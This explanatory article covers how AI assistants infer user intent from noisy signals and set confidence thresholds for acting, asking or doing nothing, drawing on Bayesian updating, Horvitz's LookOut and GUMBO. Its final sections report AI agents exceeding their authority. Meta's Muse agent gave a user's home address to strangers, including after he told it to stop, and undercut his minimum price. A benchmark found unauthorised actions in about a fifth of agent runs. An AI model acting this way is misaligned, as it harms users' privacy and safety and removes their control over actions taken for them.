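# When an AI system should act on its guess about what a user wants: confidence thresholds under noisy feedback

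## How a system forms a belief about intent from noisy signals

Intent inference means working out what a person wants from what they say and do. AI assistants constantly have to do this because people rarely spell out a request in full. An assistant that can edit a calendar or send email can also act on a wrong guess.

For example, an assistant with access to a user's mailbox and calendar might process an email in which a colleague proposes lunch on Friday. It can book the lunch, ask the user, or do nothing. Booking saves the user a minute if they want the lunch, but causes some embarrassment if they don't, because an accepted invitation is awkward to withdraw. The best option depends on whether the user wants the lunch, which the assistant cannot observe.

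A user's *intent* is what they want done in the case at hand. It can differ from their general preferences, since someone who usually enjoys Friday lunches may want this Friday free. A *signal* is anything the user says or does that bears on the intent, such as a request, an answer, a click, a correction or silence. The system's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible intents, given the signals so far. Its *confidence*, written p, is the probability it assigns to one of those intents. To *commit* is to act on one reading of the intent without asking further. An assistant that books a lunch straight away commits to the reading "the user wants this lunch".

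Suppose the user has accepted about six in ten comparable invitations, so p starts at 0.6. All the numbers in the lunch example are illustrative.

### Updating the odds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when a signal arrives, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an intent are p/(1 − p), so a confidence of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The rule is then a single multiplication:

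odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the signal is under one intent than under the other. The signal changes the system's belief only through this ratio, so even a very improbable signal leaves the belief unchanged if it is equally improbable under both intents.

Suppose the assistant now asks a neutral question, one that does not show which answer it expects, such as "Should I put Friday lunch in the calendar or keep the time free?" The *error rate*, e, is the chance that a user who considers the question still gives the wrong answer. If e is 0.1, a user who wants the lunch says yes with probability 0.9, and a user who doesn't want it says yes with probability 0.1, so the likelihood ratio of a yes is 0.9/0.1 = 9. A yes raises the odds from 1.5 to 13.5, which gives a confidence of 13.5/14.5 = 0.931. A no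 divides the odds by 9, which lowers p to 0.143.

A second yes, if it is independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 9 again. They reach 121.5, and p reaches 0.992. In general a yes is worth (1 − e)/e, and that quantity falls quickly as answers get less reliable:

| Error rate e | Likelihood ratio of a yes | p after one yes | p after two independent yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.966 | 0.998 |
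| 0.1 | 9 | 0.931 | 0.992 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.857 | 0.960 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.778 | 0.891 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The last column assumes that the answers are independent. Suppose the user misread "Friday" as Friday of next week, and the assistant repeats its question in the same words. The user misreads it again and says yes again. If the second answer just copies the first, it would be yes whichever intent is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the confidence stays at 0.931. If the second answer is equally likely to be a copy or a fresh answer, a second yes has probability 0.95 under one intent and 0.55 under the other. The ratio is then about 1.7, and p rises only to 0.959. A cruder version of the same mistake is to count the user's click on "accept" and the automatic confirmation it triggers as two independent signals.

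The same rule works with more than two intents and with feedback other than yes-or-no answers. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) study an assistant that recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and sees after each round which flight the user preferred. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has a fixed weight for each feature, drawn from five values between −1 and 1, which the assistant cannot see. The ideal assistant keeps a probability for every combination of weights. After each round, it multiplies each probability by the chance that a user with those weights would have picked the observed flight, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It then recommends the flight with the highest expected value under these probabilities.

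Language models do not reliably behave like this ideal assistant unless someone trains them to. An untuned model with nine billion parameters agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendations at close to the chance rate of one in three. Training on those recommendations raised agreement to 84%, while training on the flights users actually preferred raised it to only 69%. The users' choices are the correct answers, but training on them may work less well because the evidence in early rounds is not enough to identify the preferred flight, so the model is rewarded for lucky guesses. The ideal assistant's recommendations show what the evidence supports at each point. Both tuned models did worse when three of the user's choices were random.

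These are small models on a toy problem, and larger ones do better: *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that more capable pre-trained models revise their probabilities more consistently with the rule. Against that, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found in repeated games that updates which started out roughly Bayesian drifted away from the rule as the interaction went on. So it is safer to treat Bayes' rule as a standard for an assistant's behaviour than as a description of what happens inside one. (Whether a stated 0.9 means being right nine times in ten is an empirical matter, and one has to check it on real cases.)

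### Slips, and how often people contradict themselves

The arithmetic above takes the error rate as given. The simplest source of error is the slip, where the user taps the wrong button, skims the question, or answers while distracted. A crude model of slips treats a fixed share of answers as random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a variant in which 10% of a person's answers are random. A random answer to a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so a user who otherwise makes no mistakes has e = 0.05, and a single yes from that user can multiply the odds that the guess is right by at most 19.

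Researchers usually estimate e for real people by asking the same question twice. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had 404 participants decide, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new random order each time. On average, people departed from their own usual answer in about 6 to 20% of cases. The rate was lowest when nearly every consideration favoured the same patient and higher when the considerations conflicted. If the usual answer is what the person really wants, this range corresponds to a likelihood ratio between roughly 16 and 4.

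*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a smaller test that is closer to everyday use of AI assistants. Participants compared pairs of AI responses to questions from their own chat history, and three days later ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when the original preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight.

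Two noisy answers disagree more often than either one is wrong, so 68% agreement implies an error rate below 32%. If each answer errs independently with probability e, the two agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Setting this equal to 0.68 gives e = 0.2, which makes an answer worth a factor of 4. The same calculation gives error rates of about 0.15 for strong preferences and 0.29 for slight ones, or factors of about 5.5 and 2.4. These estimates are rough at best because they come from ten people, and the error rates are somewhat inflated because a participant who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as disagreeing. Repeated answers also vary considerably in other studies. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that respondents in one sample gave the same answer to duplicate personality questions about 73% of the time. *Dealing with Uncertainties in User Feedback*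 (Jasberg and Sizov, 2018) describes users who rated the same film trailer five times and gave ratings spread around a central value.

An error rate of 0.1 for the lunch question is therefore not absurd, though it looks optimistic for questions the user barely cares about. But retesting measures consistency, so a person who misunderstands a question the same way every time looks perfectly reliable, while one who has changed their mind looks noisy. Keswani and colleagues stress the second problem. Even with weeks of repeated choices, they could not tell from the choices alone whether a participant had wavered or had come to a different view. For a lunch, a contradiction within five minutes is probably a slip. If the yes came on Monday and the no on Thursday, the user's plans may have changed, so the assistant should give the later signal more weight instead of letting the two cancel as if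 both concerned the same fixed intent.

### Choices that are only roughly rational

Both retest studies found more contradiction where the choice was close, which a flat rate of slips can't explain. The model that most work on learning from people uses instead makes errors depend on what is at stake for the person. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, state it in a general form. If the person chooses from a set of options, and v(c) is the value of option c to that person, then

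P(the person chooses c) = exp(β · v(c)) / Σ exp(β · v(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ in the set. The probability of a choice thus rises exponentially with its value. The parameter β, the rationality parameter, sets how strongly value governs choice. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows without limit, the person always picks the best option. Economists and psychologists know this as Boltzmann-rational or noisily rational choice.

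For the lunch question, the formula gives the error rate directly. Let Δ be how much better the user considers the right answer than the wrong one. Then e = 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), and the likelihood ratio of a yes is exp(βΔ). An error rate of 0.1 corresponds to βΔ of about 2.2. Now suppose the same user is just as attentive but cares half as much about this lunch. βΔ halves, the likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 3, and a yes raises the confidence from 0.6 to only 0.818. The error rate depends on both the person and the question, so a system that measures it on important questions and applies it to trivial ones will overrate the answers to the trivial ones.

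The formula also allows more kinds of behavior to serve as signals. Jeon and colleagues point out that correcting a robot, saying a sentence or switching the robot off can each count as a choice from a set of options, provided the system can work out what the options were and what each would have led to. A person who switches a robot off could have let it carry on. Similarly, a user who deletes Friday's lunch from the calendar could have left it there, so the deletion is evidence about the user's intent. Leaving the lunch in place is also evidence, but only if the user saw the entry, because a user who never opened the calendar did not choose to keep it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the risk that, because nobody observes an implicit set of options, a system may assume the wrong set and draw the wrong conclusion.

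β can't be estimated from choices alone, because the formula contains β and value only as a product. A careful user with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences produce the same pattern of answers. The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that estimating β requires a calibration case where the values are already known. The lunch assistant could calibrate with questions whose answers it can verify, such as whether the user is in the office on Friday.

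Overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) concludes from theory and experiments that overestimates particularly harm what a system learns about a person, and that estimating β from data helps even when the person's errors are systematic biases that the model doesn't describe. In the lunch example, suppose the true error rate is 0.3 but the assistant assumes 0.1. After two yeses, its confidence is 0.992 when the evidence supports only 0.891, so its chance of being wrong is about one in nine rather than less than one in a hundred.

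Standard practice nonetheless fixes β at a single number for all feedback, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes. The paper proposes varying β so that answers given under conditions that invite bias count for less. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions the formula itself. It points to random-utility models, in which people do pick the best option but according to values that fluctuate from one occasion to the next, and argues that inferring what people want will take richer accounts of bounded rationality than one parameter can supply. The lunch case shows one defect. Under the exponential formula, the likelihood ratio grows without limit as the user cares more about the choice, but the rate of wrong taps on a phone screen stays about the same. Mixing in a fixed share of random answers, as in the 10% variant, caps the ratio and removes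 the worst of this problem.

### People who misreport their own preferences

Users' slips and imprecise choices average out over enough independent answers. But asking again doesn't help when users are sincerely mistaken about their own preferences, because they give the same wrong answer each time.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, looked for this kind of mistake in a setting close to the lunch email. They wrote 16 workplace email scenarios covering every combination of four features: urgent or not, laborious or easy to answer, from an important or less important sender, and routine or novel. Fifty people who regularly handle work email each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and picked the email in each pair for which they would rather have an AI draft, giving 750 choices in total. They then ranked the four features by how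 much each had mattered to them.

People ranked urgency highest of the four features, with a mean rank of 2.06, but it did not predict their choices. The effort of composing the reply did, and its correlation with how strongly people preferred help for a scenario was 0.597. The researchers then built simple rules to predict the choices. A rule with weights based on the stated rankings predicted 57.7% of them, and one with equal weights for all four features predicted 58.9%. Weights based on the choices themselves, with urgency at zero, predicted 61.3%.

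Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are stressful and so come to mind easily, and that "I had a deadline" sounds more professional than "I didn't feel like writing it". This fits their data, in which urgency appeared in 20.3% of the reasons people gave when choosing and 66% of the accounts they gave at the end.

The paper describes the result as a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. Effort had a mean stated rank of 2.18, barely behind urgency, so people largely recognised what drove their choices but ranked something irrelevant about as highly. The gap between the stated-preference rule and equal weights is nine choices out of 750. The behavioural weights were also derived from the same choices they predict, which probably inflates their accuracy. The results support the more modest finding that people's explanations of their preferences did not improve predictions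 here and may have made them slightly worse.

The participants were wrong about a general rule for when they want help. Lai and colleagues did not test whether they would also be wrong about a particular email. The difference matters for an assistant because a user who says "yes, book Friday" reports an intent, while a user who ticks "always accept lunches from my team" on a settings page predicts their future intents. That prediction may be almost no evidence of what they want this Friday (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Lai and colleagues conclude that systems should learn from behaviour, not surveys. This is reasonable, but the "behaviour" in their study was itself a series of choices about imaginary emails. In a deployed assistant, much of the behaviour consists of reactions to the system's own suggestions, which introduces other distortions.

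### An intent that is missing from the list

Everything so far assumes that the true intent is on the system's list. Suppose the lunch assistant considers two intents, "book Friday" and "keep Friday free", at 0.6 and 0.4, but the user wants to have lunch with this colleague next Tuesday instead. The user opens the invitation, glances at Friday, then pages forward and studies the following week. Say this behaviour has probability 0.02 if the user wants Friday booked and 0.001 if the user wants no lunch at all, since someone with no interest in the lunch would be unlikely to open the calendar.

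Neither intent explains the behaviour well, but the likelihood ratio is still 20, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 30 and the confidence in "book Friday" reaches 0.968. Probabilities over a list have to sum to one, so when every intent on it fits badly, the one that fits least badly can still get nearly all the probability. Adding a third intent, "lunch on another day", changes the result. If it has a prior of 0.1, with the other two scaled down to make room, and the observed behaviour has probability 0.5 under it, the same signal leaves "book Friday" at 0.177 and puts the new intent at 0.818.

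To notice that the user's intent may be missing from its list, a system needs to measure how badly the user's behaviour suits an intent compared with what someone who had that intent could have done. Adding a catch-all entry, "something else", is not enough, because updating it requires knowing how probable the user's behaviour would be under it, and "something else" doesn't predict any behaviour. Watching for low-probability signals is not enough either, because any signal described in enough detail is improbable under every intent, including the true one.

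*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses β to measure how well each objective in a robot's model explains a person's behavior. In the paper's motivating example, a person keeps pushing a robot arm to carry a cup closer to the table, but the robot's model doesn't include distance to the table as something people can care about. Ordinary inference estimates which of the listed objectives the pushes support. In the paper's method, the robot also estimates β and treats a low value for every objective as a sign that none of them explains the person's behavior.

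*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to shared control, in which a person steers a robot arm while the robot infers the goal and helps to reach it. For each goal on its list, the robot calculates how much effort the person would have wasted if that were the goal. It adds the effort spent so far to the least effort needed to finish from there, then subtracts the least effort needed from the start. The estimate of β for that goal is proportional to the time elapsed divided by this wasted effort. When a person heads straight for a listed goal, they waste almost no effort, so β for that goal rises. If the person's path is inefficient even for the listed goal that fits it best, β stays low for all of them.

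The robot then uses the β of the most likely intent to set how much it helps. It weights the person's input by 1/β, capped at 1, so at β = 4 the robot supplies three quarters of the movement, and at β = 1 or below the person has full control. If β falls below a threshold for every listed intent, the robot concludes that an intent is missing, asks for demonstrations, learns the new intent from them and adds it to the list.

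In one test, the path was ideal for reaching a goal that was not on the robot's list. One listed goal fit the path slightly better than the others, so ordinary confidence, the robot's probability for that goal, quickly went to 1. A robot that assisted in proportion to that probability would have taken full control from the person and driven to the wrong place. The β estimates stayed low throughout, so a robot using them would have left the person in charge.

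Eleven users then steered a simulated arm. When their goal was on the robot's list, the new method did no worse than an established way of blending human and robot control. When the task was a goal or pouring motion that wasn't on the list, users made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with the new method than with the established one, which kept pulling them towards a listed goal. Until the robot had learned the new intent, though, it helped only by not interfering, and users did about as well as with no assistance. Not interfering would already be valuable in a calendar assistant that hasn't yet learned what its user wants.

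The group was small and mostly technical, and waste is easier to measure in an arm's movement than in office tasks. The lunch example would need a comparable measure, perhaps based on the steps users normally take when they want to accept an invitation. Studying next week would then count as waste, because someone who wants Friday booked has no need to do it.

Zurek and colleagues admit that the method can mistake an extremely noisy user pursuing a listed intent for a user with a new one, because both produce behaviour that no listed intent explains. Bobu and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which the person wants something unlisted but a listed objective explains the input tolerably well, so the system mistakes the missing intent for slight noise. A longer list makes this more likely, since some entry will fit almost any single action. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor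 Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) finds the problem across the field. It reports that methods that keep explicit probabilities over goals depend heavily on their models and priors, and that methods that learn from data struggle with intents outside their training.

Bobu and colleagues expect that only more input, and more varied input, will show whether a user is distracted or wants something that isn't on the system's list. Each action may fit some entry on the list even when no single entry fits them all. For example, a user who wants Tuesday will keep returning to it, while a distracted user who pages through the calendar at random will land on a different week each time.

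## How the costs of error set the action threshold

At a confidence of 0.6 that the user wants Friday's lunch, the assistant still has to choose between booking it and leaving it alone. The probability can't settle this by itself, because an unwanted booking and a missed lunch are not equally bad. The usual way to bring in the costs dates from 1999, when Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out a decision rule for software that offers help before the user requests it. (In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can start an action.)

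### Four outcomes and one threshold

The rule concerns one possible goal and one action that would serve it. The user either has the goal or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't, so there are four outcomes. Each has a utility, a number for how good that outcome is for the user. These are illustrative utilities for the lunch:

| | User wants the lunch | User doesn't want the lunch |
|---|---|---|
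| Assistant books it | 1 | 0 |
| Assistant does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Doing nothing is worth 0.4 when the user wants the lunch, rather than 0, because the user can still accept the invitation by hand.

The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

value of booking = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

value of doing nothing = p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.6p

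At p = 0.6, booking the lunch is worth 0.6 and doing nothing is worth 0.64, so the assistant should not book it, even though the user probably wants it to. The two values are equal when p = 1/1.6 = 0.625. This is the *action threshold*, the confidence above which acting is the best of the available options.

Horvitz finds the threshold for any four utilities in the same way, by setting the two expected values equal and solving for the probability. The result is

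threshold = loss from unwanted action / (loss from unwanted action + loss from failing to act when the user wanted it)

Each loss is the difference between the two values in one column of the table. If the user doesn't want the lunch, the loss from booking it is 1 − 0 = 1. If the user does want it, the loss from not booking is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the two losses were equal, the threshold would be 0.5. If the loss from an unwanted action were nine times the loss from a missed one, the threshold would be 0.9. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses, so the units are arbitrary.

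The assistant should act when the odds that the user wants the lunch exceed the ratio of the two losses. That ratio is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and the current odds are 1.5, so a signal with a likelihood ratio of only 1.12 would be enough to justify acting.

The threshold also changes with the circumstances. In Horvitz's example, an unwanted interruption is worse for a user who is absorbed in another task, so the threshold rises. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the threshold falls. In the lunch example, suppose the colleague will invite someone else unless they get an answer in the next ten minutes. Doing nothing when the user wants the lunch is then worth 0 instead of 0.4. The threshold drops to 0.5, so the same confidence of 0.6 now justifies booking.

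Nobody knows these utilities to the second decimal place. If doing nothing were worth 0.3 instead of 0.4, the threshold would be 0.588 and the assistant would book at 0.6. But small errors like this do little harm, because the options are worth nearly the same close to the threshold. An assistant that wrongly booked at 0.6 would lose 0.04 in expected utility. Misjudging a loss by a factor of ten can do much more harm, and that can easily happen if a designer overlooks a cancellation fee.

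### Adding a question

A system can also ask the user. Horvitz treats asking as a third option with its own pair of utilities, one for a user who has the goal and one for a user who doesn't. Typically, asking is better than an unwanted action but worse than doing what the user wanted.

Suppose for now that the user's answer is always right. The assistant then does the correct thing whatever the user wants, which is worth 1, so asking is worth 0.9 after subtracting 0.1 for the interruption. Doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6p, which is greater than 0.9 only when p is below 0.167. Booking is better than asking only when p is above 0.9. Between these two thresholds is the *asking range*, where asking is better than both acting and doing nothing.

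At 0.6 the assistant should now ask, for an expected 0.9 instead of 0.64. The action threshold has risen from 0.625 to 0.90 although the costs of error are the same, because the alternative to booking has improved. The asking range can also disappear. At the old crossing point of 0.625, booking and doing nothing are both worth 0.625, so if the interruption cost more than 0.375, asking would never be the best option. (Real answers are sometimes wrong, which makes a question worth less than 0.9 and narrows the range.)

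Horvitz built these choices into LookOut, an assistant for the Microsoft Outlook email and calendar program. When the user opened an email, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to view their calendar or schedule an appointment. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or went ahead. When it went ahead, it worked out a date and time from the text, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. Users could set the utilities or specify the two thresholds directly.

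The timing of an offer also affects its value. LookOut's developers recorded how long users spent on a message before calling up the scheduling service, and found that the delay grew with the message's length along an S-shaped curve. The program therefore waited before it offered help. If the user didn't answer its question, it withdrew after a wait that depended on how likely the user was to want the service.

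An unwanted action by LookOut did little harm, because it left a draft on the screen that nobody else saw. Accepting the colleague's invitation is much harder to undo, so an assistant that does this shouldn't use LookOut's thresholds. It also shouldn't treat the probability that the user wants to see Friday's calendar as the probability that they want lunch that day, because they may open the calendar in order to decline. The paper presents LookOut as a working prototype and doesn't compare its thresholds with a simpler rule, so the case for them rests on the derivation rather than on measured benefits to users.

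### What an undo button is worth

The value of an unwanted booking depends on how easily the user can reverse it. Suppose an undo button lets the user withdraw the booking before the colleague sees it. The user still has to notice the mistake and click, so say an unwanted booking is now worth 0.5. Booking is worth p + 0.5(1 − p), which exceeds 0.9 when p is above 0.80.

An undo button only helps users who notice the error. If they notice half of their unwanted bookings, half are worth 0.5 and half are worth 0, for an average of 0.25. The action threshold is then 0.867, which eliminates two thirds of the button's reduction.

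At the other extreme, the restaurant might require a non-refundable deposit. If an unwanted booking is worth −4, booking is worth 5p − 4, and the assistant should ask unless p is above 0.98. The table compares the four cases, again with illustrative numbers:

| Unwanted booking | Its value | Action threshold if the assistant can ask | Action threshold if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward to withdraw | 0 | 0.90 | 0.625 |
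| User always notices and undoes it | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.455 |
| User notices half the time | 0.25 | 0.867 | 0.556 |
| Non-refundable | −4 | 0.98 | 0.893 |

The lower edge of the asking range is 0.167 in every row because it is the point where the system switches from doing nothing to asking, and neither option leads to an unwanted booking when answers are reliable.

The upper edge follows a simple pattern. Booking straight away risks an expected loss equal to the chance of error times the cost of the error, while a question costs 0.1 for certain. The assistant should act only when the first is smaller, so

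highest acceptable chance of error = cost of asking / cost of an unwanted booking

For the non-refundable table, an unwanted booking is 5 units worse than the correct outcome, and asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1 units. The highest acceptable chance of error is therefore 0.1/5, or one in fifty. Halving the penalty for asking would lower it to one in a hundred.

The last column matters when the user is out of reach. Suppose the assistant's confidence is 0.93, the user is on a flight, and the restaurant will release the table within the hour. The assistant should pay the deposit, since 0.93 is above the threshold of 0.893. If the user were at their desk, the assistant should ask first. The costs and the assistant's confidence are the same in both situations, so how confident it must be before acting also depends on what else it could do.

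Making errors less harmful can therefore help as much as improving inferences. An assistant with 0.85 confidence needs more evidence to act under the first row, but it could act immediately if a designer added an undo button that users reliably notice. One argument for basing thresholds on reversibility is that it is easier to judge than how much a user would mind the action.

### More than two intents

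A single threshold works because there are only two intents, so p fixes the probability of both. With a third intent, two users for whom the assistant has the same confidence in "book Friday" may need different treatment. Suppose the user might also want lunch on another day, and suppose the assistant has a more cautious action available, a tentative hold on Friday that only the user can see. These utilities are illustrative:

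| | Friday lunch | Lunch on another day | No lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book Friday | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Place a private hold | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

Even if the assistant can't ask a question and its confidence in "Friday lunch" stays at 0.6, the best action depends on what the user might want instead, which a threshold on that confidence ignores. If the remaining 0.4 is all on "no lunch", the hold is best, at 0.78, compared with 0.60 for booking and 0.64 for doing nothing. If it is all on "another day", booking is best, at 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the hold and 0.40 for doing nothing. The results differ because accepting Friday and then moving the lunch is a small nuisance, whereas accepting a lunch the user doesn't want at all is an embarrassment.

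The general method is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of its utilities under each intent, weighted by the probability of that intent. Horvitz's thresholds are a shortcut for the special case of two intents.

The private hold is rarely perfect but never very bad. One of Horvitz's design principles is that a system should do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. When LookOut couldn't identify a day and time in an email, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing an appointment. Adding a safe, partial action like these can be worth more than refining the probabilities. In the first case above, the hold gains 0.14 over the better of the two original options without any new information.

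### A language model that estimates its own costs

A designer can supply the utilities for one scheduling feature, but not for an assistant that might suggest almost anything. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to estimate them. Its assistant, GUMBO, takes screenshots of the user's computer and turns them into written statements about the user, each with a confidence level. For instance, it might infer from a wedding invitation on the screen that the user needs a suit. Whenever it adds a statement, it generates five suggestions, such as finding a cheap suit rental.

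For each suggestion, the model estimates the probability P that the user would find it of any value, the benefit B if it does help, the cost of showing an unwanted suggestion and the cost of withholding a useful one. GUMBO shows the suggestion if

P × B − (1 − P) × cost of an unwanted suggestion > −P × cost of a missed suggestion

This is Horvitz's comparison, with the value of correctly staying silent set to zero. Solving for P gives a threshold equal to the cost of an unwanted suggestion divided by the sum of all three quantities.

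The formula treats the loss from failing to help as the benefit B plus the cost of a missed suggestion, so that cost should include only harm beyond the lost benefit. A language model asked for "the cost of a missed suggestion" might well include the lost benefit too, which would count it twice. If all three estimates were 1, the formula would give a threshold of one third, but if the missed-suggestion cost only repeated the benefit, the correct threshold would be one half.

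Shaikh and colleagues found that the rule sometimes let through too many suggestions. They attribute this to the rule treating each decision as independent, when the value of another suggestion depends on how many are already on the screen. Ten suggestions might each be worth a brief interruption, but a user who gets all ten in one minute will probably stop reading them. The researchers therefore capped suggestions at one a minute. The cap is a stopgap, since it still allows sixty an hour. A more principled rule would raise the cost of an unwanted suggestion for each suggestion the user had recently seen, so that only better ones got through when the screen was busy.

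GUMBO also starts work on some suggestions without asking, but only when doing so has no irreversible side effects. It may search for places that rent suits and present the results, but it may not order a suit. In effect, this is a fixed limit based on reversibility, applied in addition to the calculation.

The study tested the probabilities more thoroughly than the costs. Eighteen people judged statements that the system had inferred from 200 of their emails and rated about 76% correct. The system's confidences had a Brier score of 0.17. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), so lower is better. Giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18, so the system's confidences were only slightly better than the average accuracy at separating true statements from false ones. Shaikh and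 colleagues nonetheless call them well calibrated. Most of the error was underconfidence, which the researchers prefer to overconfidence because it is less likely to erode trust. That is reasonable when unwanted actions are the worse mistake, but an underconfident assistant also asks unnecessary questions.

The rule requires the probability that a suggestion will be useful, not the probability that a statement about the user is true. A system might correctly infer that someone is going to a wedding but wrongly assume they would like help with a suit.

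### Being sure and being allowed

Everything so far assumes that the assistant is allowed to take any action on its list, but often it isn't. Being confident that a user wants something doesn't give the assistant permission to do it. A human secretary who is certain that a manager will approve a contract still can't sign it for them, and an assistant that is 99% sure its user would pay the restaurant's deposit may have no authority to use the credit card.

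One could try to model permission by subtracting a penalty for lost control, say 0.15, whenever the system acts without permission, even if the user wanted the result. A wanted booking is then worth 0.85 and asking is worth 0.9, so asking is better at every level of confidence, including certainty. More evidence about the user's wishes doesn't help, because the penalty applies whether or not the guess is right.

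A large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty for acting without permission, but an assistant shouldn't charge a user's credit card without permission just because it found an exceptionally good restaurant. It is safer to treat permission as a filter. The system first removes the actions it has no authority to take, then compares the expected values of the rest, which include asking for permission.

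The filter still requires guesswork, because users grant permission in ordinary language or through vague settings, and the system has to work out what they meant. This problem arose in a widely reported case in September 2026, when Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent, Muse, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed to a sale with a stranger, gave him Robb's home address and, when he arrived, sent a message saying Robb was there. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes Robb's screenshots, which show that the keyboard was listed for 15 Canadian dollars and that the buyer waited outside for more than twenty minutes, then left a negative rating.

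Robb later learned that he had chosen "always allow" when Muse first requested access. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, this setting let Muse automatically send buyers template messages that included the pickup address Robb had entered. He had assumed Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer. According to Mint, Meta replied that its review had found no breach of his privacy controls, and it promised to make the permission prompt clearer.

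The exact cause is uncertain. Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, a Greek-language column that draws on the Guardian, reports that Muse gave Robb a different explanation. Muse said that he had supplied the address as a pickup point and separately approved automatic replies, and that it had wrongly taken the two together as permission to share the address. This doesn't refute Meta's explanation, because a language model's account of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence about what caused it. The column also reports that Robb told Muse to stop sharing the address and had friends test it, after which Muse gave the address to five more people. If that is accurate, an unclear prompt can't be the whole explanation.

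Robb did want to sell the keyboard, so low confidence about his goal doesn't explain the episode either. But selling it involved several acts, and mistakes in some could do much more harm than in others. Telling a buyer that the keyboard is still available does little harm if it's wrong. Accepting a low offer is worse, and nobody can take back a home address once a stranger has it. Mint describes the problem as a gap between permission for a task and approval of each action within it. One click on "always" removed the request for approval from all of these acts, however much harm a mistake could do.

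Even if Meta is right that Muse stayed within its permissions, the agent still acted badly. A permitted action still needs a higher expected value than the alternatives. Muse may have had permission to send "Yep, I'm here!", but it had no good evidence that Robb was at home. A standing permission, like the setting "always accept lunches from my team", may also be weak evidence of what the user wants this time. In a separate error, which Meta acknowledged, Muse indicated to a buyer of another item that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had explicitly set.

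Another problem is that software may have access its user doesn't remember granting. If that access was on by default, the setting is poor evidence that the user agreed to it. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, which carries reporting by Reuters, describes a Meta employee who found that Muse could read notifications on Android phones by default. Meta maintains that Muse accesses other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant.

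### How often agents exceed their authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) systematically tested how often AI agents exceed their instructions. They turned 44 documented cases of this into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions it doesn't authorise. In one task, the agent may diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but it may not post there from the user's account.

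The test environment did not block unauthorised actions, because an agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to do so. Each task could also be completed properly. The agent could contact a simulated user, who answered questions and refused improper proposals but didn't volunteer where the limits were. The researchers ran four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, totalling 6,864 runs.

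Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and program. Overall, it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Completing the task did not indicate restraint either, since 19.1% of completed runs included an unauthorised action.

The study compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it would cause such harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. An agent that weighed costs as Horvitz's rule requires should be noticeably more reluctant in the harmful version. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the study didn't measure how confident the agents were or how large the losses would be.

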